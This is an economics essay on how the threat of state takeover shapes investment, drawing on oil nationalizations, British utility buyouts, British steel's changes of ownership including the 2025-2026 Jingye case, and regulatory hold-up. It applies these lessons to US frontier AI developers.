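In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. As they explain in VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, they measured the price against its long-term trend, and their results held when they compared each country with itself over time. Oil is well suited to this question because its price is set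 on a world market, and a single country's takeover will seldom move that price much. This makes cause and effect easier to tell apart than in most of the investment studies.

The evidence is still weaker than the number of countries suggests. Every country faces the same world oil price in a given year, so 47 years of data contain only 47 yearly prices. Mahdavi (2014) gives another reason why takeovers come in waves: a government has much less to lose by nationalizing oil once other governments have done it. When prices soared in the 1970s, governments may have been copying one another as well as responding to the price.

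Companies and governments could in principle write contracts that prevent such takeovers. In *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) asked why companies and governments so often fail to do so. They used a commercial tax simulator to calculate what each government would receive at different oil prices under 2,468 contracts in 38 countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Under most contracts, the payments rose in nearly a straight line with the price.

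Governments want to avoid a collapse in revenue when oil is cheap, and an oil company can insure them by taking on some of the price risk. The company pays more than it otherwise would when prices are low and keeps more when they are high. But the more the company keeps at high prices, the more the government could gain by seizing the field. In an invented example that ignores production costs, two contracts both pay the state $40 a barrel when oil sells for $50. Under the first, the payment rises or falls with the oil price by 50 cents for each dollar, and under the second, by 80 cents.

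| Oil price | State receives, 50-cent contract | Company keeps | State receives, 80-cent contract | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $0 | $24 | $6 |
| $50 | $40 | $10 | $40 | $10 |
| $100 | $65 | $35 | $80 | $20 |

Suppose a takeover would cost the state $25 a barrel in lawsuits, lost expertise and damage to its reputation. Under the 50-cent contract, the state gains from a takeover once oil passes $80. Under the 80-cent contract, it gains only once oil passes $125, but when oil falls to $30 it receives $6 a barrel less than under the 50-cent contract.

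In Thomas and Worrall's model, no takeover happens, because the company knows exactly what the government would lose and sets its terms to match. Stroebel and van Benthem assume that the company can only guess at this loss. Terms that would deter even a government with little to lose give the country poor insurance, so takeovers may occasionally happen even under the best available contract. Stroebel and van Benthem's statistical tests support their model's main predictions. Takeovers were more likely when prices were high, when the country could run oil production well itself and when it had little to lose by breaking the contract. Countries with more to lose also got better insurance. The study covers only fields already in operation and deliberately leaves aside how the threat affects the decision to invest in them.

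The expected loss from takeovers depends on when they happen as well as how often. Suppose a project has equal chances of being worth $100 million or $300 million, and the overall probability of an uncompensated takeover is 10%. If takeovers strike at random, the expected loss is 10% of the $200 million average, or $20 million. If they happen only when the project succeeds, the government takes a fifth of successful projects and the expected loss is $30 million. Investors who multiply the average risk by the average value will therefore underestimate their expected loss when takeovers target successful projects.

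Compensation can make this worse if the government deducts the owners' past profits from it. Engel and Fischer's *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation* quotes President Salvador Allende's speech to the United Nations about Chile's copper takeover. Chile subtracted each company's profits above 12% a year since 1956 from its compensation, so companies that had earned more in good years received less for their mines.

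### What carries over to American AI developers

The link between takeovers and high asset values is probably the most useful result for AI. Much of what investors pay for in a frontier developer is the chance of extraordinary success, which is also when a government would most want control. If a takeover is likely only in that case, even a small overall probability of one could remove much of the firm's value, unless the compensation reflects the success.

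An oil company has little influence over the world price, so the oil studies contain no estimate of how a company's spending changes its risk of expropriation. AI developers would need such an estimate, because their research can make a takeover more likely.

Stroebel and van Benthem's result on expertise suggests that takeovers of AI developers are less likely for now. An oil state with experienced engineers can run a field after seizing it, but Washington would still need the developer's own researchers.

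The evidence on sunk spending applies more to data centers than to training runs, which can pay for themselves much faster. It supports the direction of the effect but gives no usable percentage. The United States has long had stronger constraints on its rulers than most of the countries in these studies. AI owners are also worried about changes within one country over a few years, and Bohn and Deacon's relationship disappears at that scale. When Acemoglu and Johnson ran their test on the 41 former colonies with incomes above the world median, the estimated effect on investment was about as large as in the full sample, but so imprecise that it could be zero.

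American owners can also sue their government and enforce many of its contracts. This weakens Acemoglu and Johnson's main reason for thinking that private agreements cannot protect investors against a state. Courts may be slow to act in a national emergency, and Anthropic's mixed results this year show that owners cannot count on winning. Still, an American developer has more to gain from negotiating its compensation in advance than an oil company does in a country where the government controls the judges.

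The small number of frontier AI firms is another obstacle. Personal quarrels and political friendships average out across hundreds of manufacturers or thousands of oil contracts, but they could decide what happens to any one of a handful of AI companies. A national score for property rights would not have reflected the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic or the later White House accord, and it would have implied the same risk for Anthropic and OpenAI throughout.

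## Firms that knew the date: British electricity, tramways and telephones

In Victorian and Edwardian Britain, some owners knew years ahead when the state could take over their business and how it would calculate the price. Parliament let private companies build tramways and electricity networks on condition that the local council could buy them later. The main telephone company held a licence that ended on December 31, 1911. These companies are the closest historical match to an AI developer that expects a takeover at a known capability level.

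### The tramway terms

Under the Tramways Act of 1870, a council could buy a private tramway 21 years after the promoters received permission to build it. The council had six months to act, and if it did nothing, the chance returned every seven years. The hazard rate of a takeover was therefore close to zero for two decades and then jumped for a few months at a time. The section of the Act quoted in *Manchester Carriage and Tramways Co v Swinton and Pendlebury Urban District Council*, a 1905 House of Lords case, set the price at the tramway's "then value", with no compensation for past or future profits or for the compulsory sale. The price covered land, buildings and plant that were suitable for the business and in use.

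When judges later applied these "tramway terms" to the telephone network, they valued the plant at what it had cost to build, less depreciation. Suppose a tramway cost £100,000 to build and its track and cars have lost 40% of their value. The council pays £60,000, which is £140,000 less than the £200,000 a private buyer would pay for the business. But if the owners lay another £1,000 of track just before the sale, the price rises by nearly £1,000, because new track has hardly depreciated. Marginal compensation is therefore close to one for new plant in use and zero for spending that raises profits without adding plant, such as advertising. As the date nears, owners have reason to keep buying useful equipment but to stop building up the business. We can't tell from the wording of the Act whether tramway companies behaved this way, but the telephone company left a much fuller record.

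### Electric lighting after 1882

The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 gave councils a similar right to buy out electricity suppliers. The bill originally let them buy after seven years, but a Commons committee extended this to 14 and the Lords to 21, as the physicist Lord Rayleigh recounted in a later Lords debate recorded in Hansard. The price was again the value of the plant at the time of purchase, with nothing added for goodwill or profits. This was harsher for electricity than for tramways because electrical technology was changing so fast. A dynamo bought in 1883 might be obsolete by 1904, even if the network around it was earning well.

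Rayleigh objected that investors would bear the whole loss if a company failed, while the council could buy it cheaply if it succeeded. He also pointed out that an electricity company would start small and raise more money as it grew, but that once much of the 21 years had passed, it would be unable to attract new capital and would hesitate to make improvements. Starting small protects the investor in Thomas and Worrall's model, but a fixed end date removes that protection and makes the later stages the hardest to finance.

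A longer term would only postpone this problem, so Rayleigh proposed treating electricity like gas, with a rule letting companies pay higher dividends if they cut their prices. Parliament instead chose the longer term, extending the 21 years to 42 in August 1888, and gave councils less scope to obstruct private companies. In London the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, counted the 42 years from a single date in August 1889. In a question recorded in Hansard in 1895, a member of Parliament complained that a company starting then would have less than 42 years before it had to sell.

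### The purchase clause and the crash

Companies began raising money for electricity supply in 1887, when they could see the change in the law coming, and many had been waiting for it. This timing suggests that the 1882 terms had held them back. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) compare this explanation with another, a stock market scandal. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the public in London. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which made arc lights, and to the companies that had bought rights to its equipment. In August, when Parliament passed the Act, Brush's directors paid out the money from these rights as a special dividend and gave themselves bonuses. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay secret bank loans, and the shares collapsed. The following year no supply company raised money on the London Stock Exchange,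 and three small equipment makers raised £34,500 between them.

The purchase clause applied to companies that supplied electricity, not to those that made generators or lamps. Yet when Brush, an equipment maker, offered 5,000 new shares in 1887, investors took only 1,354. This suggests that the clause was not the only problem, though it could still have hurt equipment makers indirectly because they depended on supply companies for orders. Ediswan, a lamp maker untouched by the scandal, easily raised £44,600 in 1884, so investors had not turned against everything electrical.

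Immature technology accounts for some of the delay. Brush's standard generator powered too few lamps to produce light as cheaply as its buyers had expected, and better machines arrived during the decade. But Rayleigh noted that many mills and large ships already had electric light, so the equipment worked well enough on a small scale. Gas companies were powerful rivals, but they competed with electricity both before and after the law changed in 1888, so their competition cannot explain why so many supply companies appeared then.

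Companies could also avoid the Act. Its powers covered public streets, so the Liverpool Electric Supply Company, founded in January 1883, ran its cables over roofs without asking the council. It doubled its capital in 1887, before the amendment. Kennedy and Delargy treat Liverpool as proof that the Act did not stop capable entrepreneurs. By their own figures, however, the company had raised only £20,000 by the end of 1887 and raised another £249,000 from 1888 to 1894. Nearly all its growth came after Parliament relaxed the Act, so the original terms may still have held back its investment.

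Kennedy and Delargy also call the early fears of municipal purchase "badly misguided", because councils usually paid well. They identify 17 companies that councils bought before 1914, only one of them by compulsion, and calculate an average return to shareholders of 11.1% a year. Liverpool's council grew impatient as the local company prospered and bought it in 1896, four years before it could have forced a sale. It paid £405,000 for shares with a market value of £406,250, which compensated the owners for the years of profit they gave up.

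These returns show that a firm can do well by negotiating before the date. They are weaker evidence about the original Act, since most of the 17 companies started after 1888. They also exclude the companies that the terms deterred people from founding. The 1882 Act probably delayed large public networks, but the crash explains much better than the Act why funding became scarce so suddenly and why the equipment makers remained weak. It is impossible to tell how much of the Act's effect came from the purchase clause, because the 1888 reform also reduced obstruction by councils. Brighton's council, for example, had obtained permission to supply electricity but refused to use it.

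### The telephone company before 1911

By 1894 the National Telephone Company had absorbed its main private competitors, and its only serious challenger was the Post Office, according to BT's *Private and municipal telephone companies*. When the company's licence ended, it would lose the right to run most of its exchanges, and the state had no duty to buy them. But the country could hardly do without telephones.

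Each side could therefore exploit the other's dependence to demand better terms. In Hansard (1905), Lord Stanley, the minister responsible for the Post Office, predicted that without an agreement the company would raise its charges, let the service deteriorate, build up a cash reserve, and then name its price in 1911. To avoid this, the Post Office could build a second network, but its engineers put the cost at £13.25 million, and the money would earn nothing until the licence ended. Stanley was defending a deal he had just made, so he had reason to make the alternatives look bad. Still, the government gave much the same explanation in Hansard (1911), saying that without a promise to buy, the company would have had "no inducement of any kind" to keep its plant up to date.

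Under the 1905 agreement, the state would buy the network at the end of 1911 on tramway terms. It would pay for plant that was by then in use or being brought into use, as Mataura Ensign's *Awarded £12,515,000* (1913) explains. It could object to unsuitable equipment, and arbitrators would settle disagreements. Press' *National Telephone Company* (1913) adds that the state would pay nothing for goodwill or profits, except on private lines that needed no licence and in four areas where the licence ran longer. The agreement also limited the company's charges and set conditions for maintaining and developing the network. Some members of Parliament feared that the company would unload old equipment on the state at a high price.

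The company kept expanding. In the 1905 debate, a member put the network at roughly 250,000 telephones, and Press gives about half a million at the transfer. Both figures are approximate, but they give no sign that the owners had stopped investing.

A growing telephone network needs cables with spare wires for future customers, but the 1905 terms did not clearly cover wires that nobody would use before 1912. In October 1908 the company told the Post Office that building such plant was not in its interest and that it would have to cut its construction staff, as the minister Sydney Buxton reported in Hansard (1908). Members of Parliament spoke of 6,000 dismissals. Buxton replied that the company had so far dismissed people mainly because a trade slump had reduced orders, and he gave a similar explanation in Hansard (1909). The slump makes it hard to say how many people lost their jobs because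 of the coming transfer, but it does not explain why the company said that building spare plant was not in its interest.

Buxton's answers to complaints about maintenance fit the terms of the agreement. In August 1909 he told the Commons that the purchase price would depend on the condition of the plant, which gave the company a direct interest in keeping it in order. When another member asked whether extending the network was not equally important, he replied, "That is another point" (Hansard 1909). A third member alleged that the company had dismissed its canvassers, who found new subscribers and so created goodwill for which the state would not pay. Buxton doubted the allegation.

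To fill the gap, the Post Office built underground lines and leased them to the company until 1911, and in 1909 it reached a separate agreement with the company for some spare plant to use after the transfer. But in Hansard (1913), Buxton's successor, Herbert Samuel, admitted long delays in Dublin because the Post Office had found no spare wires there or in many other places. Samuel had an interest in blaming the previous owner, but the shortage matches what the company had said in 1908.

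*Inventing telephone usage* (Kay, 2014) disputes the older view that restrictive government policy delayed the spread of telephones in Britain. It covers 1877 to 1893, so it weakens the idea that the licence held telephones back from the start but does not bear on the missing spare wires.

### The price of the telephones

The company claimed £20,924,700, and in January 1913 the arbitrators awarded it £12,515,000, or 60% of the claim. The two sides disagreed mainly over which plant to exclude as "spare" or "not in use" on the last day of 1911, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Claim for £20,000,000* (1913), so the company had been right to doubt that the state would readily pay for spare wires.

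The award was about ten times the company's net income in 1911, whereas the Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act, 1844* had set the price of a railway at 25 times its average annual profits. The company's shares fell sharply after the award, so investors had expected more even though they had known the formula for eight years. Applying a formula based on cost also takes a great deal of work. Evening Star's *Expensive Arbitration* (1913) reported that the inventory of the company's possessions ran to hundreds of volumes and cost a quarter of a million pounds.

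### Paying for late modernization

Swiss hydropower law deals with the last years of a concession more directly. Cantons and communes grant companies the right to use a river for up to 80 years. When the concession ends, the public authority can normally take the dam, pipes and turbines for free and the electrical equipment for fair compensation. The company has to keep everything in working order until then. On these terms alone, it would have little reason to install a better turbine near the end, so federal law entitles it to compensation for modernization and expansion that it carries out with the authority's agreement, up to the value that remains after normal depreciation.

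Suppose a turbine costs 40 million francs, lasts 40 years and goes into service ten years before the concession ends. Without the rule, the company has to earn back the whole cost in ten years. With the rule, if the turbine depreciates evenly, the company can recover up to 30 million francs from the authority, or 75 centimes per franc spent, and has to earn back only 10 million plus interest. The company needs the authority's consent first, so it can't install equipment that the authority does not want. The law is an example of how to repair the incentive, but it is unclear how much extra modernization has resulted, since some owners may invest because they expect a new concession.

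### A date and a capability threshold

An AI developer that expects a takeover at a certain capability level is in a similar position to the telephone company. It can still fund projects that pay for themselves before it reaches that level. For slower projects, it has to consider whether the state's price would include their value. Purchase terms like those for the tramways would favor data centers over research.

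However, owners cannot postpone a fixed date by investing less. The telephone company would have lost its licence at the end of 1911 no matter how few wires it laid, but an AI developer can stay below a capability threshold by training a weaker model. When the date is fixed, investment does not change the takeover probability, so the term p′ × (V − C) in the investment condition is zero. With a capability trigger the term can be large, so the British cases may understate how much a developer would hold back. They may also overstate it, because the telephone company was certain to lose its business, while crossing a threshold might only make a takeover more likely.

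A date is also beyond dispute. If the takeover depended on a model's capability instead, officials would have to measure it with tests, and the developer knows more about the model than they do and may gain from a low score. The model might also reach the threshold years earlier than either side expected. Even with six years between the agreement and the transfer to notice the problem and negotiate a remedy, the Post Office ran short of spare wires.

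The Swiss method of compensation could work without a known takeover date, because the price, cost less depreciation, can be calculated for any day. It would suit data centers better than models, which lose their value much faster. Officials would also have to approve each investment in advance, and a developer in a race might not wait for their answer.

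## British steel: eighty years of changing owners

Unlike the telephone company, Britain's steelmakers had no fixed date for a state takeover, because after 1945 the ownership of their industry depended on elections. The state bought the main companies in 1951, began selling them in 1953, bought them again in 1967 and sold them in 1988. In July 2026 it took over the part of the industry still called British Steel. If the threat of a takeover discourages investment, steelmakers should have invested least when nationalization looked likely.

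### The first takeover and the first sale

Labour won the 1945 election on a manifesto that promised public ownership of iron and steel, but Parliament did not pass the Iron and Steel Act until November 1949. Under a compromise with the House of Lords, the government had to win another election before it could take the companies. A state corporation took over about 80 of them on February 15, 1951, so shareholders had more than five years' warning.

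The Act transferred the companies' shares to the state, but the companies kept their names, boards and managers, which later made them easier to sell. Shareholders received government stock in exchange, in an amount based on share prices from before the bill appeared in October 1948. Investing profits in new plant after that added almost nothing to the compensation, which in theory gave companies a strong reason to stop investing.

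The steelmakers kept investing anyway. The industry drew up a large modernization plan in 1946, and the following year several companies formed the Steel Company of Wales to build a huge works at Port Talbot, which opened in 1951. Steel was so scarce after the war that the companies could expect to sell everything a new works made. Lenders also provided much of the money for Port Talbot, and they could expect repayment whoever owned the shares.

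The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951, and their Iron and Steel Act of 1953 set up an agency to sell the companies back to private investors. The Act also created an Iron and Steel Board, which set maximum prices. Companies needed the Board's approval for large projects, but it could not order them to build anything. The agency never sold Richard Thomas and Baldwins, a big maker of sheet steel.

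### Did the threat of renationalization depress investment?

Labour promised to renationalise steel at the 1955, 1959 and 1964 elections. The industry's yearly capital spending rose from roughly £50 million to £60 million in the mid-1950s to about £100 million in 1958 and close to £200 million in 1961. By 1965 it had fallen back to about £50 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but prices rose far too slowly to explain such large changes.

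The timing of the peak and fall in investment fits the theory. Investment was highest soon after Labour lost its third election in a row, when a takeover was at least several years away. It collapsed as Labour's chances improved and stayed low after Labour won in October 1964. In 1965 the companies made a record 27 million tons of steel, yet they invested about a quarter as much as in 1961.

However, the government had arranged part of the peak in investment. Wales and Scotland both wanted a new strip mill, which rolls steel into wide sheets for products such as cars. In 1958 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, decided that each should have one. The government agreed to lend up to £120 million, more than half of what the whole industry spent in 1961. Of this, £70 million was for Richard Thomas and Baldwins, which already belonged to the state and so had no renationalization to fear. The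 other £50 million was for Colvilles, a private Scottish company that doubted it could sell that much sheet steel. The boom is therefore poor evidence that private owners had stopped worrying about Labour.

Weak demand, new capacity and price controls could also explain the fall. Steel output dropped by about a sixth between 1960 and 1962, just as the new mills were starting up. Companies with idle furnaces have little reason to buy more, whether or not they expect a state takeover. When demand recovered, their new plant could meet much of it. The board's price ceilings also limited what new investment could earn.

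The threat of a state takeover probably did reduce spending in the last two or three years before 1967, when owners could see that the state would soon reorganize the works. It cannot have been the main influence in the 1950s, when spending roughly doubled even before the government's loans. Demand and cheap public money seem to have mattered more than the politics of ownership.

### The state as investor

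Labour nationalized the industry for the second time in July 1967. It merged 14 major companies into the British Steel Corporation, which started with 250,000 employees, according to *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The state now owned the plant, so it could invest without fear of hold-up.

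The state-owned corporation then invested too much. In 1973 a Conservative government approved a ten-year plan to spend £3 billion and raise capacity to 36–38 million tonnes a year. The oil crisis began that autumn and demand fell. Ministers also delayed closing old works because whole towns depended on them. By the early 1980s the corporation was making less than half of the planned tonnage. In its worst year, 1979–80, it lost nearly £1.8 billion, including write-downs of its plant. Private owners would probably have abandoned the plan sooner, although steelmakers across Europe also built too much in those years.

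After closures and heavy job cuts the corporation became profitable again, and Margaret Thatcher's government sold it in December 1988 for about £2.5 billion. Labour did not renationalise it after returning to office in 1997. For most of the next three decades, private owners had little reason to fear a takeover, and the industry kept shrinking. Britain made 2.5 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, less than a tenth of its 1965 output. The National Audit Office points to high energy costs and a worldwide surplus of steel. Secure ownership was not enough to attract investment when new plant was unlikely to earn back its cost.

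British Steel, privatised in 1988, merged with a Dutch steelmaker in 1999, and India's Tata Steel bought the combined business in 2007. Tata kept Port Talbot but passed the works at Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire, to a private equity firm, Greybull Capital, in 2016. In 2019 Greybull asked the government for £30 million to cover a cash shortage and did not get it. The business became insolvent, and the state paid £604 million to the official who ran the insolvency.

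### Jingye and the argument over aid

The Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought the business in March 2020. Press reports put the price at £50 million to £70 million, although the accounts of Jingye's British holding company record £30 million in cash. Jingye said it would invest £1.2 billion. It later built a new caster for steel billets, a factory supplying the forklift industry and a £10 million storage facility for rails.

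Jingye says it restored British Steel to profit within a year and kept putting in substantial funds (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). The National Audit Office found that the company had made losses since 2021, so any profit was brief.

The largest project was to replace the blast furnaces, which make steel from iron ore, with electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap. Jingye wanted the government to share the cost. In January 2023 the government offered £320 million, and that September Jingye asked for £744 million. The government's final offer, on March 24, 2025, was £500 million, the same amount Tata was receiving to convert Port Talbot. Jingye rejected it the next day. It called the conditions onerous, said it was losing £700,000 a day (about £255 million a year), and prepared to close the furnaces.

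Nothing in this sequence suggests that Jingye held back because it feared losing the works to the state. If anything, its power to close them gave it leverage. A government assessment had estimated that closure could reduce local output by up to £802 million over five years and eliminate up to 10,000 jobs. If Jingye had paid for the new furnaces by itself, it would have had a weaker case for aid. This resembles hold-up with the roles reversed, since the company could exploit the state's dependence on the works. But a company losing that much money may also want to stop, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was stronger.

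Even the officials in charge did not expect a takeover. In 2023 they advised that the national security case for keeping blast furnaces was "not substantiated". On March 28, 2025, they recommended letting the company close them. Three days later they learned that shipments of raw materials were going elsewhere, leaving only days' worth of stock above the minimum. A blast furnace that cools is difficult and expensive to restart. On Saturday, April 12, Parliament met and passed an emergency law. An investor who had read the officials' March advice would have put the probability of a takeover close to zero two weeks before ministers took control.

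### Fifteen months of control without ownership

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* allows a minister to direct a steelmaker to keep its plant in use. If the company disobeys, or if there is a risk that it will, the minister may do anything with the plant that the company could do. Disobedience without a reasonable excuse is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Officials barred Jingye's representatives from the Scunthorpe site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Jingye still owned every share but had lost effective control, so in practice the state took over in April 2025.

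Almost nobody invested in the works after that. By the end of January 2026 the government had provided £359 million, of which only £1 million went into investment. The rest paid for raw materials, wages and other running costs. The business department told the National Audit Office that it wanted to avoid projects that a later transformation of the company might make unnecessary. Jingye had no reason to pay for improvements to a plant it could not enter. Production fell short of its target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old and poorly maintained.

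By May the government had provided about £484 million, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026). An AI developer could deteriorate faster in the same position, with officials controlling its work while the old owners kept the shares. Neither side might want to finance the next model, and the current one would soon be out of date.

The second law, UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), was enacted on July 15. The next day a minister told the House of Commons that British Steel was in public ownership. The transfer had happened outside working hours, before Parliament received the regulations that ordered it. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the minister calls nationalisation the only viable way to protect a company whose products the country's infrastructure needs.

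### What Jingye will be paid

Neither law sets a price. Under the 2025 Act, the minister "may" pay compensation and may create a scheme for it. Under the 2026 Act, an independent valuer decides what the company was worth, following rules that ministers set by regulation. Opposition members proposed limiting compensation and financial aid together to £500 million unless the Commons approved more, but the government defeated this by 287 votes to 157 (Hansard, 2026). House of Lords amendments require the valuer to take account of environmental and safety liabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry Nationalisation Bill*. In July the government said it would appoint the valuer in the autumn and that compensation "could be nil". In early September, Parliament's register listed two sets of regulations under the Act, both about the transfer.

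ABC News' *Chinese company demands compensation from the UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports Jingye's claim that Britain was willing to offer "almost zero compensation". The government says it sought a commercial deal with Jingye but did not expect to get value for taxpayers. It has not published an offer, so outsiders cannot check Jingye's claim.

Jingye wants to recover all the losses from its investment, while the government wants to pay what the company was worth. In June 2025 Jingye said it would try to recover up to £711 million in debts owed by British Steel, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *British Steel brought back under UK govt control*. But a business with old furnaces, a contaminated site and losses of £255 million a year may be worth nothing, however much its owner has spent on it. In that case V is zero, and paying nothing leaves no uncompensated loss from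 the takeover, because Jingye would have lost its money before the state took the shares.

The state's spending complicates the valuation. Under the 2025 Act, the government can reclaim the cost of running the plant as a debt from British Steel or from other companies in Jingye's group. If the valuer deducts this cost, nearly half a billion pounds, the rescue will help to push the price to zero. But ignoring the rescue might not help Jingye, because the valuer could then be pricing a closed steelworks. The price therefore depends largely on the date the valuer uses and on what the regulations allow the valuer to assume.

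Jingye turned to international law before the transfer. *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that by June 12 it had begun consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China. The business secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Commons in June that Britain was complying with its treaties and that the owner's nationality had played no part in the decision. In July Jingye reserved the right to go to arbitration. On August 25 it repeated its demand for compensation and threatened to use every legal means available. It had still received no substantive reply, according to *Jingye renews compensation demand following UK nationalization of British Steel* (SteelOrbis, 2026).

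### Why governments nationalize and privatize in cycles

*Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (2010), by Roberto Chang, Constantino Hevia and Norman Loayza, offers an explanation of such reversals, though it deals with natural resources. In its model, private ownership gives people stronger incentives to work well, while state ownership spreads the income more evenly. The better choice depends on conditions such as the price of the resource and the tax system. When the price is high, private ownership can leave so much of the income with a few people that the government prefers to nationalize. The government sells when the price falls and efficiency matters more, so each reversal can make sense at the time.

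This invented example illustrates the logic using public revenue instead of equality. Suppose a tonne of steel costs a private firm £40 to make and costs the state £50. The government taxes private profits at 40%. If the steelworks closes, unemployment benefits and lost taxes cost the government £20 for each tonne no longer made.

| Steel price per tonne | Government's result under private ownership | Government's result under state ownership | What the government prefers |
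|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £16 in tax | £30 profit | State ownership |
| £50 | £4 in tax | £0 | Private ownership |
| £35 | £20 cost of closure | £15 loss | State ownership |
| £25 | £20 cost of closure | £25 loss | Closure |

The £80 and £50 rows follow the resource model. The other two rows add the possibility that a private owner will shut the works, which gives the state a second reason to nationalize, at the bottom of the market. The 2026 takeover is an example of this second case.

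The earlier changes of ownership fit the model only loosely. Steel was scarce and valuable when Labour first nationalized it, but spending and profits were weak by the second nationalization in 1967. Both times, the election of a different party mattered more than the price of steel. The model also associates sales with low prices, but Thatcher's government sold the corporation once it was profitable, partly because investors were unlikely to buy a company losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

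The two reasons to nationalize give owners opposite incentives. In a rising industry, owners have the same reason to hold back investment as an AI developer near a capability threshold. In a declining industry, the state takes over firms that are failing, so an investment that makes the works viable lowers p, and p′ in the investment condition is negative. Owners who expect compensation below the firm's value then have an extra reason to invest, because they are more likely to keep a healthy firm. But if they expect a rescue on generous terms, with C above V, they have a reason to neglect the plant and wait.

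Paying Jingye nothing would at least avoid rewarding neglect. The 2026 Act can apply to any British steelmaker, and other owners will be watching the valuation. During the debate on the bill, the MP for Motherwell described a plate mill whose private owner had kept most workers at home for most of two years, and asked whether the new law could be their safety net. The state can protect such workers without paying the mill's owner more than the mill is worth.

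A frontier AI developer could face either kind of takeover. Officials might take it over because its next model alarms them, or because it is running out of money while hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on its models. In the second case, the owners' stake might already be worth little, and compensation based only on its current price would not repay what they had spent on research.

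## How regulators can take a firm's returns without taking the firm

A government can control the prices an electricity or telephone network charges, so that the owners keep their shares, managers and equipment but lose most of the income they built the network to earn. Economists call this regulatory hold-up. The government avoids having to run the network, and avoids the argument over compensation that usually follows a takeover.

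In an invented example, a company spends $1 billion on an electricity network that will last 25 years and serve a million homes. Running it costs $60 million a year. If investors require a 7% return, the company needs another $86 million a year to recover the construction money, so each home has to pay $146 a year. The regulator promises that price, but once the network is finished it allows only $70. The company still collects $10 million a year more than it spends on running the network. Closing it would bring in only scrap value, so the company keeps operating. That $10 million a year is worth about $117 million today, so the owners have lost nearly 90% of their investment even though they still own all their shares.

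In Helm's (2009) account, politicians promise before construction that prices will cover average cost, which includes the capital. Afterwards they can push prices down towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, without interrupting service. Even a well-meaning regulator may be tempted to do this, because cheap electricity helps customers and the network already exists. Elsewhere, Helm notes that some supporters of renationalizing British utilities argue against fully compensating investors.

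This distrust can raise what customers pay even if the regulator keeps its word. If the company in the example sees a 20% chance of getting only $70, it will not build unless the regulator promises about $165 instead of $146.

### Why utilities are exposed

Some companies have much more to fear from regulators than others. According to Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, utilities are vulnerable because their equipment has little use outside the business and their customers are mostly local voters, who reward politicians for low prices. A company that exports its output, or whose machines would be useful elsewhere, is safer.

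Officials gain further leverage when a license is about to expire. The private electricity company in La Paz, Bolivia, had a license that ended in 1990, and talks on a new one were due to begin in 1984. From 1984 on, the company almost stopped investing. By 1992 it still had no secure license and faced a possible sale at book value. That value was low because the accounts treated its generators as fully depreciated, although they still worked well. Its customers meanwhile paid the lowest average electricity prices in Bolivia.

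### How a regulator can make its promise credible

Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, model a utility and a regulator that deal with each other repeatedly. Demand varies at random, and the regulator is tempted to underpay for what the utility has already built. As in Thomas and Worrall's model of foreign investment, the regulator may keep its promise because it needs more investment later. In simplified form, it does so if

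saving from underpaying now ≤ discounted value of the investment that would stop

The saving is largest just after the utility has built a lot. The utility's threat to stop investing is weakest when demand is flat and customers need little new capacity.

Gilbert and Newbery ask when this threat is strong enough to support efficient investment. They find that rate-of-return regulation, where the regulator sets prices to yield a certain return on capital, supports efficient investment in a wider range of conditions if a constitution guarantees an adequate return on capital "prudently invested". The guarantee limits how much the regulator can save by underpaying, so a weaker threat is enough to deter underpayment. Rate-of-return regulation also supports efficient investment in a wider range of conditions than regulating prices alone.

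A country without such a guarantee may restrain its officials in other ways. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of rules can work if something prevents arbitrary decisions, but long-term investment does not happen without a credible commitment. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute Britain's commitment to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts.

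After Jamaica became independent in 1962, its government told the telephone company that it wanted to renegotiate the license, end the assured rate of return and allow no more price increases. The company's foreign parent stopped all investment. A new owner resumed investment in the late 1960s, but in the early 1970s a regulatory commission held prices down so far that the country's private utilities were again unwilling to invest, and the state eventually took them over. Regulatory hold-up can therefore lead to a state takeover, because a government that has driven away private investors may have to invest its own money.

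When Jamaica privatized its telephones in the late 1980s, it wrote a high rate of return into the license and left the regulator little discretion. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, concede that this looks inefficient in the abstract, but consider it a pragmatic answer for a government that had difficulty making credible promises. Spiller also warned that such a generous license might tempt a later government to reopen it. Argentina instead kept wide discretion when it sold its telephone network. Only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies, and within months of the sale the government changed the licenses on its own authority.

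Five countries are too few to measure how much commitment matters, and they differed in many ways besides regulation. Jamaica is the most convincing case, because investment there stopped twice after officials restricted prices.

### When regulators refused to pay for nuclear plants

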